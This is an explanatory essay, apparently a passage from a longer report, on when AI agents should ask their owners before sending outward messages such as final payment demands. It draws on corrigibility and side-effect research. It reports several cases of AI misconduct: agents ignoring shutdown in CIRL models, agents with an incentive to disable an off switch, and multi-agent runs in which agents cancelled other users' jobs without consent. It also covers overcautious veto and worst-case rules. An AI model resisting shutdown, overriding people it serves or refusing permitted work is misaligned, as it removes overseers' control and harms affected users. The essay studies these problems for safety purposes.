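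Neth also separates deferring to an answer from learning from it, since an agent that only learns from an answer can still overrule it. If 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, Rob loses nothing by listening to her, but it will book the hotel whatever she says. Its behaviour then depends on its starting beliefs, which are presumably as hard to specify correctly as its goals. This is a good reason to enforce an owner's refusal through the agent's permissions rather than leave it to the agent's own calculation.

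Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the human rational but give each side information that the other lacks. In their example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the deletion code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs if the code runs:

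| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. The best the human can do is approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff is 7/4. So always asking is not the best policy, even when the human is perfectly rational.

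The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed. The accounts agent would need to include the ledger entry, the draft and any earlier reminders in its question. But Garber and colleagues also show that partial communication can make an assistant defer less, so a slightly more informative question may not help.

A question can also fail because the human doesn't take it as a warning. In Tong's warehouse, the operator can't see the damaged shelf and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. The operator would therefore approve the grab, since its expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. The robot foresees this, doesn't ask, and brings down the shelf. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a problem, the operator would stop it as soon as it asked. A bare request to send a final demand could fail in the same way, since the owner may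 see it as routine. The agent should say what risk it sees, and it should ask rarely enough that the human takes its questions as warnings.

Repeated decisions can also give an agent a reason to ignore a shutdown command. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave consider a robot with 100 rounds to play and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. If it proposes the bad action and the human tells it to switch off, it does better by staying on and proposing the other action. Adding a third reply, "wait", removes most of this conflict, because the human can then reject one proposal without ending the robot's work. Freedman and Gleave also drop the assumption that answering questions places no burden on the human. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be safe but practically useless. The failures they describe are often mild, because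 the robot usually pauses or seeks more information and is unlikely to carry out the action the human just rejected.

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises the more basic problem that a system may lose its reason to defer to people if it has mistaken beliefs about what they want. The first version of an advanced system may contain such errors, and people need to be able to redirect it anyway. *New paper*, a summary by the research institute MIRI, describes Carey's alternative as a system that obeys shutdown commands as long as one small, verified part of it works. The off-switch game still explains well why asking is valuable, but it gives little assurance that an agent will ask, because the agent itself calculates whether asking is worthwhile.

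### Does irreversibility deserve an extra penalty?

A developer could make an agent more cautious by subtracting a penalty from the value of any action it can't reverse. The main objection is that this counts the same loss twice. In the running example, the £4,000 is already the cost of losing the customer for good, compared with £100 when the mistake was repairable. The comparison between acting and asking also already includes the value of keeping the choice open.

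Suppose the developer nevertheless subtracts £400 from the value of any final action. If the owner is away and the agent must choose between sending and silence, the expected value of sending falls from £50 to −£350. The agent then stays silent and gives up £50 on average. The OECD chapter warns of a similar mistake in environmental economics, where authors sometimes treat option value as a separate component of what a forest is worth. According to the chapter, option value is only a reminder to decide rationally.

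Dixit and Pindyck seem to disagree, since they count the lost option as part of the cost of investing. A firm needs to add that cost if it compares investing today only with never investing, because that comparison leaves out waiting. If waiting is already one of the choices, adding the cost counts it twice. Likewise, an agent that has already compared sending with asking would count the lost option twice if it made a separate deduction for it.

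The best argument for a penalty is that the agent's estimates may be wrong in a predictable direction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent overconfident in its estimates will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective. An agent trained to finish tasks may well lean towards overconfidence. The UK AI Security Institute attributed its agents' actions against outsiders mainly to persistence on a hard task, although that was one unusual test and doesn't show that the agents had misjudged the risks.

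Suppose the accounts agent puts p at 0.3% when it is really 3%. It sends the letter without asking because 0.3% is below the limit, and on average this costs the firm £100 more than asking would have. If the estimate had been right, asking would have cost only £8 more on average than sending the letter. When the agent's estimates are this unreliable and asking costs little, it makes sense to lean towards asking.

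A small penalty is enough for that. If the agent loses £10 for sending a final demand without approval, its lower limit falls from 0.5% to 0.25%, and it asks about this letter. At £20 or more, it would ask about every letter, even one it was certain was harmless, so the developer could just write a rule requiring it to ask. The penalty is for cases where the developer suspects a bias in the agent's estimates but can't measure it. If the developer knew that the estimates were ten times too low, multiplying them by ten would be more precise.

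A penalty on every irreversible action will discourage the agent from sending letters that the owner has approved, or urgent letters when nobody is available to ask. Penalizing the agent only for skipping a question that the owner could have answered in time avoids both problems.

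## How should an agent allow for reactions it cannot predict?

The accounts agent rarely knows p, the chance that the final demand will drive the customer away. Its options depend on why it is uncertain.

The agent may not know who will read the letter, because the address in the ledger may be out of date and whoever receives the letter can forward it. Before sending it, the agent can check the address against a recent reply and leave out details that the wrong reader shouldn't see.

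An agent may also know what kind of person the recipient is without knowing how such people react. It can then base its estimate on past cases. If the firm has sent final demands to 200 long-standing customers and 12 of them left, 6% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the next one will leave.

Past cases are much less useful once people know how agents behave and use that knowledge strategically. Suppose the agent withdraws a demand whenever the customer disputes it. Customers who would have paid may learn that they can avoid paying by disputing. At p = 10%, if a third of them do this, the average income from a letter falls from £450 to £300, and the firm could not have predicted the fall from its older records. The economist Robert Lucas similarly warned in 1976 that patterns in people's behaviour can disappear once a government bases its policy on them. To anticipate this,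 a developer has to ask what recipients would gain by changing their behaviour.

### Deciding with a range of probabilities

Suppose the agent knows only that p lies between 2% and 30%. Sending is worth 500 − 4,500p pounds, which is between −£850 and +£410. It breaks even at p = 1/9. Philosophers and statisticians call such a range an imprecise probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the standard way to learn from new evidence is to update every probability in the range.

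If the owner can answer a question for £20 of their time, asking is the best choice throughout this range. The agent needs a way to handle the range only when the owner is unavailable or the question costs too much.

The usual approach is to pick a best guess and maximise expected value. With a guess of 10%, the agent expects to gain £50 and sends the letter. With 16%, the middle of the range, it expects to lose £220 and does not send it. If the agent has no evidence that favours either guess, its decision depends on an arbitrary choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of rational choice and counts imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to it.

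In their 1989 paper on maxmin expected utility, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a worst-case rule its standard form. Each act f gets the value

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where C is the set of probabilities the decision maker considers possible, u is the worth of an outcome and E_P is the average under P. The decision maker chooses the act with the highest J. Here J is −£850 for sending and zero for silence, so the agent stays silent. The rule uses the worst average in the set and not the worst outcome, which would be −£4,000.

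Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences fit this formula exactly when they satisfy certain axioms. The distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires someone who is indifferent between two acts to find a random mixture of them at least as good, because a mixture can hedge. The theorem doesn't establish that an agent ought to have this aversion, and whoever builds the agent must still choose C. Only the upper end of the range matters for this letter, so the same rule would favor sending it if the developer believed that p was at most 10%.

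The standard objection to worst-case rules is that they can forbid nearly everything. Suppose a thank-you note earns goodwill worth £1, and an offended customer would again cost £4,000. Under the worst-case rule, the agent may send the note only if it can be sure that the chance of offence is no more than 0.025%. Nobody could be sure of that with a stranger. Rob Pike, for example, took offence when AI Village's agent thanked him.

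This objection depends on silence being safe. If silence would also lose the firm its separate £2,000 claim, the agent should send under the worst-case rule, because the worst average result of sending is a loss of only £850.

Intermediate rules consider more than an act's worst case. One takes a weighted average of the best and worst values. Under this rule, the accounts agent would send the letter if the worst case got less than about a third of the weight. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes another rule, maximality, under which an agent should prefer one option to another only if it is better under every probability in the set. Sending is better than silence at 2% and worse at 30%, so the agent may do either.

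*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares such rules, including E-admissibility, which is stricter than maximality and permits an option only if it is the best one for at least one probability in the set. For example, a milder letter might be worth 90 − 900p pounds. Neither the final demand nor silence is better than this letter across the whole range, so maximality permits it. But for every p in the range one of the two is better, so E-admissibility rules it out. Both rules still permit both the final demand and silence, so the developer has to add a tie-break. One that always favours silence brings back the problem with the thank-you note.

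### Can a model predict the reaction?

The agent could try to narrow the range of possible reactions by having a language model play the recipient. Researchers have compared simulated people with real ones in surveys, experiments and customer service, and the results depend heavily on what the model has to predict.

Models predict typical reactions fairly well. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the average answers of real and simulated people across 133 survey questions. *Beyond Averages* (2026) reports correlations above 0.85 between several models' predictions and shoppers' actual preferences among combinations of brand and promotion.

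They can also help an agent choose between drafts. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) tested models on pairs of headlines from a news site's randomised tests, selecting pairs with clearly different click rates. Claude Opus 5.5 picked the more popular headline 72.1% of the time (chance is 50%). A much smaller model scored 53.7% when asked directly and 86.5% after training on records of clicks, so training on what people did helped far more than using a bigger model. But no text-only method did much better than chance at predicting how long people would watch a video.

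Predicting one person is much harder. When Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question, the models' predictions explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the remaining variation between people. In all four datasets, using the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the models' predictions. People's inconsistency doesn't explain most of this failure, because about 61% of the variation persisted in a dataset where participants answered the same questions twice. Most of that stable part was specific to the question, and people's earlier answers recovered 58% of it, compared with about 10% for the model. The accounts agent can therefore probably predict this customer's reaction better from a note of how they responded to the last reminder than from a detailed description of them.

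Descriptions of people can also mislead an agent. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models people's demographic details and asked the models to predict those people's survey answers. No model beat the strongest simple statistical baseline, and the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than that baseline on questions about values in 63 countries. They also exaggerated differences between groups. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

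Those four models are no longer the newest, but the general problem has persisted. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) reports that frontier models predicted individuals' behaviour with an accuracy of 0.393 to 0.418. The team's own model, Chiron, trained on records of human behaviour, reached 0.504.

Simulated people are also too agreeable. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns and the people in 15.3% of theirs, and simulators used less accusatory language than the people did. The customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Jung and An cite work in which simulated customers voiced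 half as much resistance as real people who hadn't bought. An agent that relied on such simulations would probably underestimate how many people its letters offend.

Simulated reactions can vary less than human ones, which is most serious for rare, strong reactions. In three of the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues studied, the typical spread of simulated answers was about half to two-thirds of the human spread. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes the same narrowing in experiments on business decisions, where simulated choices clustered on a few values.

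To see roughly how much this could matter, suppose that anger at a letter follows a bell curve and that customers leave if their anger is more than two standard deviations above average. About 2.3% of them would leave. A model that gets the average right but has only 63% of the human spread would put the figure at about 0.08%, thirty times too low. That is below the 0.5% limit for asking the owner, so an agent that trusted the simulation would send the letter without asking, even though the true figure is above the limit. Real anger may not follow a bell curve, and these studies mostly measured ordinary answers, so the actual error could be smaller or larger.

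Training a model on human answers can widen the spread of its answers without improving its predictions about individuals. In one comparison by Ahn and colleagues, training raised the typical spread from 63% to 93% of the human level, but the trained model captured less of what made each person's answers distinctive. Such a model might estimate how many of 1,000 customers will be furious, but not which ones.

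*Augur* (2026), which describes a system for rehearsing reactions to product and policy changes, provides the most favourable evidence. It compares simulated reactions with real public ones in 16 cases, mainly by the share of real concerns that the simulation anticipated, and concludes that the simulation is a faithful proxy for the substance of real reactions. The comparison doesn't measure how many predicted concerns never arose, so a simulation that listed every possible complaint would score well. An agent therefore shouldn't use the simulation to set p, but it can use it to find possible complaints. If a simulated customer objects that the invoice has already been paid, the accounts agent can check the bank records or mention the possibility to the owner.

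### Whose losses count?

So far p has mattered only because the firm could lose a customer. Suppose a wrongly sent demand also costs the customer £600 in legal advice. At p = 10%, sending is still worth £50 to the firm, but the customer's expected cost of £60 brings the total for both sides to −£10. An agent that serves only its principal would therefore send the letter, while one that weighs both sides equally would not.

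A good reason to give the customer's loss some weight is that the customer never accepted the risk and can't instruct the agent. An owner also can't give an agent permission that the owner doesn't have. If it would be wrong for the owner to threaten legal action without checking whether the bill had been paid, delegating the job doesn't make it acceptable. Negligence law is similar. Since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman sued the maker of a ginger beer that a friend had bought for her, British courts have held that people owe reasonable care to those they can foresee harming, even without a contract. Agents also make letters very cheap to send, so senders lose a practical reason to be selective.

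The main objection is that an agent which weighs everyone equally isn't really acting for its principal. Collecting a debt means doing something the debtor won't like, and a customer who owes the money has no right to be spared the demand. That is a good reason to ignore the customer's displeasure at paying, but it doesn't apply to the £600, which the customer spends only because the firm made a mistake. The agent could also give the customer's losses partial weight. In this example, it should hold back if it values each pound the customer loses at more than about 83p of the firm's money.

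Asking the owner doesn't always protect the customer. Suppose the customer will never buy again and there is a 50% chance the demand is mistaken. Sending it is worth £250 to the firm on average and costs the customer £300. An owner who looks only at the firm's accounts will approve it. A duty to third parties therefore has to limit what the principal can approve, through the law, the developer's rules or the agent's objective. Some penalties on side effects build other people's interests into the objective.

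### When someone else makes the last choice

When an agent's message leads to harm, it is often only because another person then chose to do something. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person usually breaks the causal link between the first person's act and the harm. If the accounts agent sends an accurate reminder and a dishonest employee of the customer uses it for blackmail, the employee, not the firm, caused the harm.

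This excuses less than it might seem to, because Hart and Honoré don't treat an act as fully voluntary if the person is mistaken or under pressure. Jake Moffatt chose to buy a full-price ticket, but only after Air Canada's chatbot gave them false information, so on this view the purchase doesn't relieve the airline of responsibility. Likewise, a customer's decision to hire a lawyer because of a wrongful demand doesn't relieve whoever made the demand.

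The excuse is also weaker when the reaction was foreseeable. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), young offenders escaped at night while the officers in charge of them slept, and damaged a yacht. The offenders acted deliberately, but the House of Lords held that the Home Office could still be liable, because the officers were there to prevent this kind of thing. By the same reasoning, a developer who knows that public accusations attract harassment can't put all the blame on the harassers. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen, because a test based only on what the developer predicted would reward developers for not considering how people might react.

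A consequentialist would object that the harm to the victim is the same whoever acted last. This objection is fairly persuasive when the agent is deciding whether to send a message. If there is a 5% chance that a reader will use the message to harm someone, the agent should count that 5% in full, however blame might be divided afterwards.

If an agent counts every reaction in full, people can control it with threats. A debtor who threatens to do something terrible if sent a reminder would never get one, and other debtors would learn to do the same. This is a reason to give little weight to harm that recipients threaten in order to get their way. But if a threat endangers someone else, the agent should take it to the owner rather than decide alone.

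### Many copies of one agent

A clerk who misjudges customers affects one firm, but if 10,000 firms use the same model with the same instructions, its misjudgement affects all their customers. Among 10,000 clerks, some would be too bold and others too timid, so their errors would partly cancel, which doesn't happen with identical agents. If each firm's agent sends one final demand and p is the same everywhere but unknown, the firms together gain £4.1 million if p is 2% and lose £8.5 million if it is 30%. The developer can correct every copy at once, but only after noticing the problem.

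Copies can also interfere with each other when they reason alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents that shared a record of past results had to divide up requests to complete up to eight jobs. Groups running OpenAI's Sol model completed 7.25 jobs on average when each agent also received a different number, and 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The overall share of requests for the most popular option barely changed, but agents that received different numbers were less likely to all do the same thing at once.

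Agents that judge independently create a different problem. Suppose several agents discover the same security flaw and each can publish it. If publishing would do more harm than good, one overoptimistic agent is enough to cause the harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can occur even when no agent is selfish or biased.

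In their model, an action has a true value V, and each of N agents sees V plus an independent random error. Each acts if its estimate is positive. If V is negative and each agent has a probability q of wrongly judging it positive, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

When V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, q is about 16%. The chance of a wrongful action is then about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

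This formula assumes independent errors, which copies of one model don't have. If five copies made exactly the same error, the chance of a wrongful action would stay at 16%, but all five would then act. Real copies fall in between, because they see different information and a model's output is partly random. Repeated runs of a single agent have a similar effect. If it decides to publish in 1% of independent runs, there is a 63% chance that it does so at least once in a hundred runs.

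Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each agent could require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of their model, the best threshold rises from zero for a single agent to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. Alternatively, the group can take a majority vote or let one arbitrary member decide, such as the tallest. This last rule is practical for a firm, which can let just one of its agents contact customers.

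They also discuss whether the people affected should get a vote. Strangers who receive an agent's messages almost never get one, but the agent can consider whether most of them would agree to being contacted. That requires predicting typical opinion, which models are better at than predicting rare anger, but this test wouldn't protect the few who would be furious.

The curse also works in reverse when any one agent can block a good action. If five agents must all approve an action whose true value is +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one wrongly blocks it. Adding more independent reviewers, each with a veto, can therefore make a firm's agents nearly useless.

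The strongest objection to conformity comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that mavericks and whistleblowers often did good, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember the successes better, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action too strongly. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects their conclusion because of the historical record. The objection is weaker for an AI agent whose principal will listen, because the agent can report the security flaw to that principal without publishing it.

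### Agents that serve different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether agents that can talk to one another avoid many of these problems. It used 77 scenarios in which several users' requests competed for a shared resource, and compared a single agent serving everybody, called a coordinator, with teams where each user had their own agent. The scenarios involved a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. The tests used up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

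Teams whose agents could exchange messages still did worse than the coordinator in every setting. With the shared computing budget, teams running Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. In the clinic, when the facts about urgent patients arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams both booked the patient in time and rebooked whoever lost their slot in 70% of cases, compared with 85% for the coordinator.

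Other users were third parties to each agent, and agents often overrode them. In the computing budget runs, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a developer who looked only at the total score would have missed the problem. In the group orders and bookings, 65% to 77% of team runs included at least one edit that went against a user's explicit request.

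Agents failed partly because they didn't know what people wanted, but better predictions of people's wishes wouldn't fix two other failures. In the group orders and bookings, someone had sent the user's request to the agent that made the final commitment in 94% to 99% of runs, but that agent had the message in view in only 47% to 67%. In the clinic, when Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose information had arrived piecemeal, the agent handling the case already had all the facts 57% of the time.

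Simple changes to the procedure helped. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders and bookings with a check that blocked the final commitment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of the reruns with the check, compared with 46% without it. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised Opus 5 teams' success from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The researchers used a model to judge consent and didn't check its labels against human judgement, but they scored the outcomes mechanically. The check on unread messages helps only people who can reach the agent before it acts, so it doesn't protect someone who receives an unexpected final demand.

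## Can a penalty on side effects make an agent cautious?

If an agent's objective includes only the firm's money, the agent ignores the £600 that a customer spends on a lawyer. The developer could add that cost by hand, but nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone. Researchers call this the side effects problem. Much of the work on it dates from 2018 to 2021 and comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The usual proposal is an impact measure, a formula that scores how much the agent has changed its surroundings. The developer subtracts that score from the reward.

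### The general form

These methods describe the world as a set of states. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. For the accounts agent, a state might record whether the letter is still a draft, and the reward might be the money the firm collects.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the penalised reward as

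r(s, a) − β × d(s_new; s_base).

Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and s_new is the state that follows. The deviation d measures how much worse s_new is than the baseline state s_base, or how different it is from it. The weight β sets how much the deviation matters.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent that makes omelettes has to break eggs, so a ban on irreversible actions would stop it from working at all. With a penalty, a large enough task reward outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, but the agent still has a reason to walk around a vase instead of knocking it over if the detour takes only a few seconds.

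A penalty on side effects works only if its weight is right. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that the useful range can be narrow. Developers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does its job. If the steps are too large, they can skip the useful range, and an agent that did nothing at one weight causes damage at the next.

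### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, which works well if only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Once the person has eaten it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt. The researchers call this fault interference. Similarly, an accounts agent with this baseline would have some reason to block a payment that a customer makes without a reminder, because the payment changes the ledger.

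The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But this baseline can cause a different fault called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work to reduce the penalty. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. An accounts agent that had persuaded a reluctant customer to pay could likewise reduce its penalty by refunding the money.

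*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, starting from the current state. The penalty applies to each change once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by reversing the change later. To catch delayed harm, the method also simulates what would follow if the agent acted now and then did nothing, and if it did nothing from now on. Without these simulations, an agent could put a vase on a moving belt and receive no penalty, because the vase would still be whole one step later.

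Even with the simulations, this baseline gives an agent no reason to clean up after itself. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens a door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent takes the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so closing the door earns the agent nothing. An accounts agent that had sent a demand to the wrong customer would be in a similar position. It would already have taken the penalty, and sending a correction would add another because it would count as a new change.

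Offsetting is therefore sometimes desirable. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should undo changes that were only a means to its goal, such as the open door, but not the results that made the task worth doing, such as the intact vase. They conclude that none of the existing baselines makes this distinction. Naiff and Goel (2023) also point out in *Low-impact agency* that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions based on it.

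Both inaction baselines also treat doing nothing as harmless. As Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018, a car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so a penalty measured against that crash wouldn't count coffee spilled in the car. If the accounts agent lets a legal deadline pass and the firm loses its £2,000 claim, the penalty is zero. The 2020 paper defends this by arguing that an agent doesn't cause what would have happened by default. That is a reasonable way to define a side effect, but it leaves out the harm that results from not acting.

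### Three ways to measure change

An obvious way to measure deviation is by how hard it would be to return to the baseline. This detects irreversible changes but treats them all alike. Breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both make the baseline unreachable, so both get the maximum penalty. An agent that has to break one vase therefore has no reason to spare the rest.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead considers every state the agent might want to reach. Let R(s; x) be the reachability of state x from state s. It is 1 if the agent is already there and falls towards 0 as the journey gets longer or less certain. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

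d(s; s_base) = (1/N) × Σ max{R(s_base; x) − R(s; x), 0},

where N is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them. A hundred broken vases rule out more states than one does, so they cost more.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The developer gives the agent a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect under goal i after taking action a in state s. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these values compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

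penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

The method divides this by Σ Q_i(s, ∅), the total the agent could achieve by doing nothing now, then multiplies the result by a weight λ and subtracts the product from the task reward. The idea is that an action that preserves the agent's ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the goal the developer should have specified.

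The absolute value bars in the formula mean that AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because a penalty on losses alone would leave an agent free to disable its off switch. An agent that has done this can pursue almost any goal better than one that people have turned off.

The future-tasks method, from the 2020 paper, rewards the agent for keeping other tasks possible. Each possible task i is to reach a goal state, which takes N_i(s) steps from state s. With a discount factor γ below 1, the basic method adds a reward proportional to the average of γ^N_i(s) over all tasks. This reward alone causes interference, since taking the sushi keeps every future task involving sushi possible. The full method therefore compares the agent with a hypothetical second agent that has followed the baseline, and replaces the exponent with the larger of the two agents'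 step counts. The first agent then gets no reward for a task that would have been impossible under the baseline. In worlds without chance, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

### The final demand in five states

A small version of the running example shows what these measures can and can't detect. Suppose the letter can be in one of five states: draft, shelved, sent, paid and customer lost. All five can be reached from the draft, and the agent can take a shelved letter out again. For simplicity, there are no refunds or reconciliations, so "paid" and "customer lost" lead to no other state. A state counts as reachable (1) if any path leads to it, including one that depends on the customer's choice, and as unreachable (0) otherwise. The baseline is the draft.

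| State | What can still follow | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | all five | 0 |
| Shelved | all five | 0 |
| Sent | sent, paid, customer lost | 2/5 |
| Paid | paid | 4/5 |
| Customer lost | customer lost | 4/5 |

The penalty correctly distinguishes drafting from sending. But it scores the best and worst reactions the same, because each rules out the other four states. AUP would also score them the same if its extra goals were to reach each of the five states.

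An agent that looks ahead therefore expects a final penalty of 4/5 for sending a letter, whatever the chance p that the customer leaves. With a weight of £500, this is a flat deduction of £400, the same one that kept the agent silent in the earlier example. The deduction applies even when the customer is certain to pay happily.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. If "paid" has a weight of 0.6 and each of the other states 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 for ending at "paid" and 0.9 for losing the customer. This solves the problem, but only because someone has told the agent which reaction is good. These measures were appealing because they might work without that information.

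### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

The early experiments were proofs of concept. In one of the 2018 tests, the agent can push a box into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. Even the careful push is irreversible, because the agent ends up on the wrong side of the box. On a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (best), penalising only the loss of the ability to return to the baseline state scored 0, while relative reachability and AUP scored close to 1. In the sushi test, a badly designed penalty was worse than none. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while one using relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0.

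In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds. Each gridworld tested one behavior: keeping a crate out of a corner, not bumping into a person, leaving the off switch alone, not undoing the agent's own work, or not interfering with a moving pallet. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) passed all five tests when the agent had a perfect model of its world, and four when it had to learn without one. Relative reachability passed three, and an ordinary agent passed two. Giving AUP five random auxiliary goals was enough to prevent side effects.

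In these tests, the agent never finished when the penalty weight λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue nothing else, so the scaled penalty for finishing was exactly λ. Finishing therefore earned 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

The 2020 future-tasks experiments included puzzles in which collecting a coin was irreversible. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start lost that reward with its first coin, so it had no reason to be careful with anything else. In the largest puzzle it caused three side effects per episode, as many as an agent with no such reward. The exact future-tasks method caused none in the puzzles it could handle but ran out of memory on the largest. A neural-network approximation caused about one side effect there.

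*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) described avoiding side effects as a "large and unsolved problem" and introduced a harder test. The test is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns. Its side effects are the damage it does to green patterns that don't affect its reward.

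Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used AUP with a single extra goal, which they generated automatically from what the agent saw while moving at random. They compared it with the same learning method without a penalty:

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | higher | 28% of the level without a penalty |
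| Remove patterns | about the same | about 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while other cells grow at random | 111% | 39% |

These are good results for a method that was given no information about green cells, although they varied with the setup. In a separate set of runs on the easy task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

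They also tried penalizing the agent for the number of cells that had changed since the start. This often prevented more damage than AUP when nothing moved by itself, but when other cells grew at random, the agent wandered about and usually earned no reward. This matters for outward actions because customers also change their minds and pay their bills on their own.

The people in these tests don't form opinions of the agent or change their plans because of it. The person in the sushi test eats, and the one in Turner's test walks back and forth. We can therefore learn little from the results about strangers who do react to an agent.

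### A penalty for language-model agents

Language-model agents have no list of states over which to compute reachability. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP by replacing its values with scores from other models, called overseers. The agent rates each possible action, and each overseer q_i scores it as well. The chosen action is the one with the highest

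U(s, a) − λ × Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

where U is the agent's own rating and a₀ is a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The method also adjusts the weight as it goes. After each action, λ changes by η × (loss − α), where the loss is 1 if something went wrong and 0 otherwise, α is the failure rate the developer will accept and η is the step size.

Suppose the accounts agent rates sending a letter at 8 and staying silent at 3, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by 7 in total. The agent sends the letter if λ is below 5/7, or about 0.71. With η and α both at 0.1, each angry customer raises λ by 0.09 and each quiet letter lowers it by 0.01, so nine quiet letters cancel the increase from one angry customer.

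Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over n actions can't exceed

α + ((λ_max − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ_max is the weight at which the agent always chooses the default. The bound holds however hostile the situations are, provided that the default is always safe and that the overseers' scores for every other action differ from those for the default. If all the letters are like the one above and λ starts at 0, the bound is 18% for the first 100 letters and about 11% for the first 1,000.

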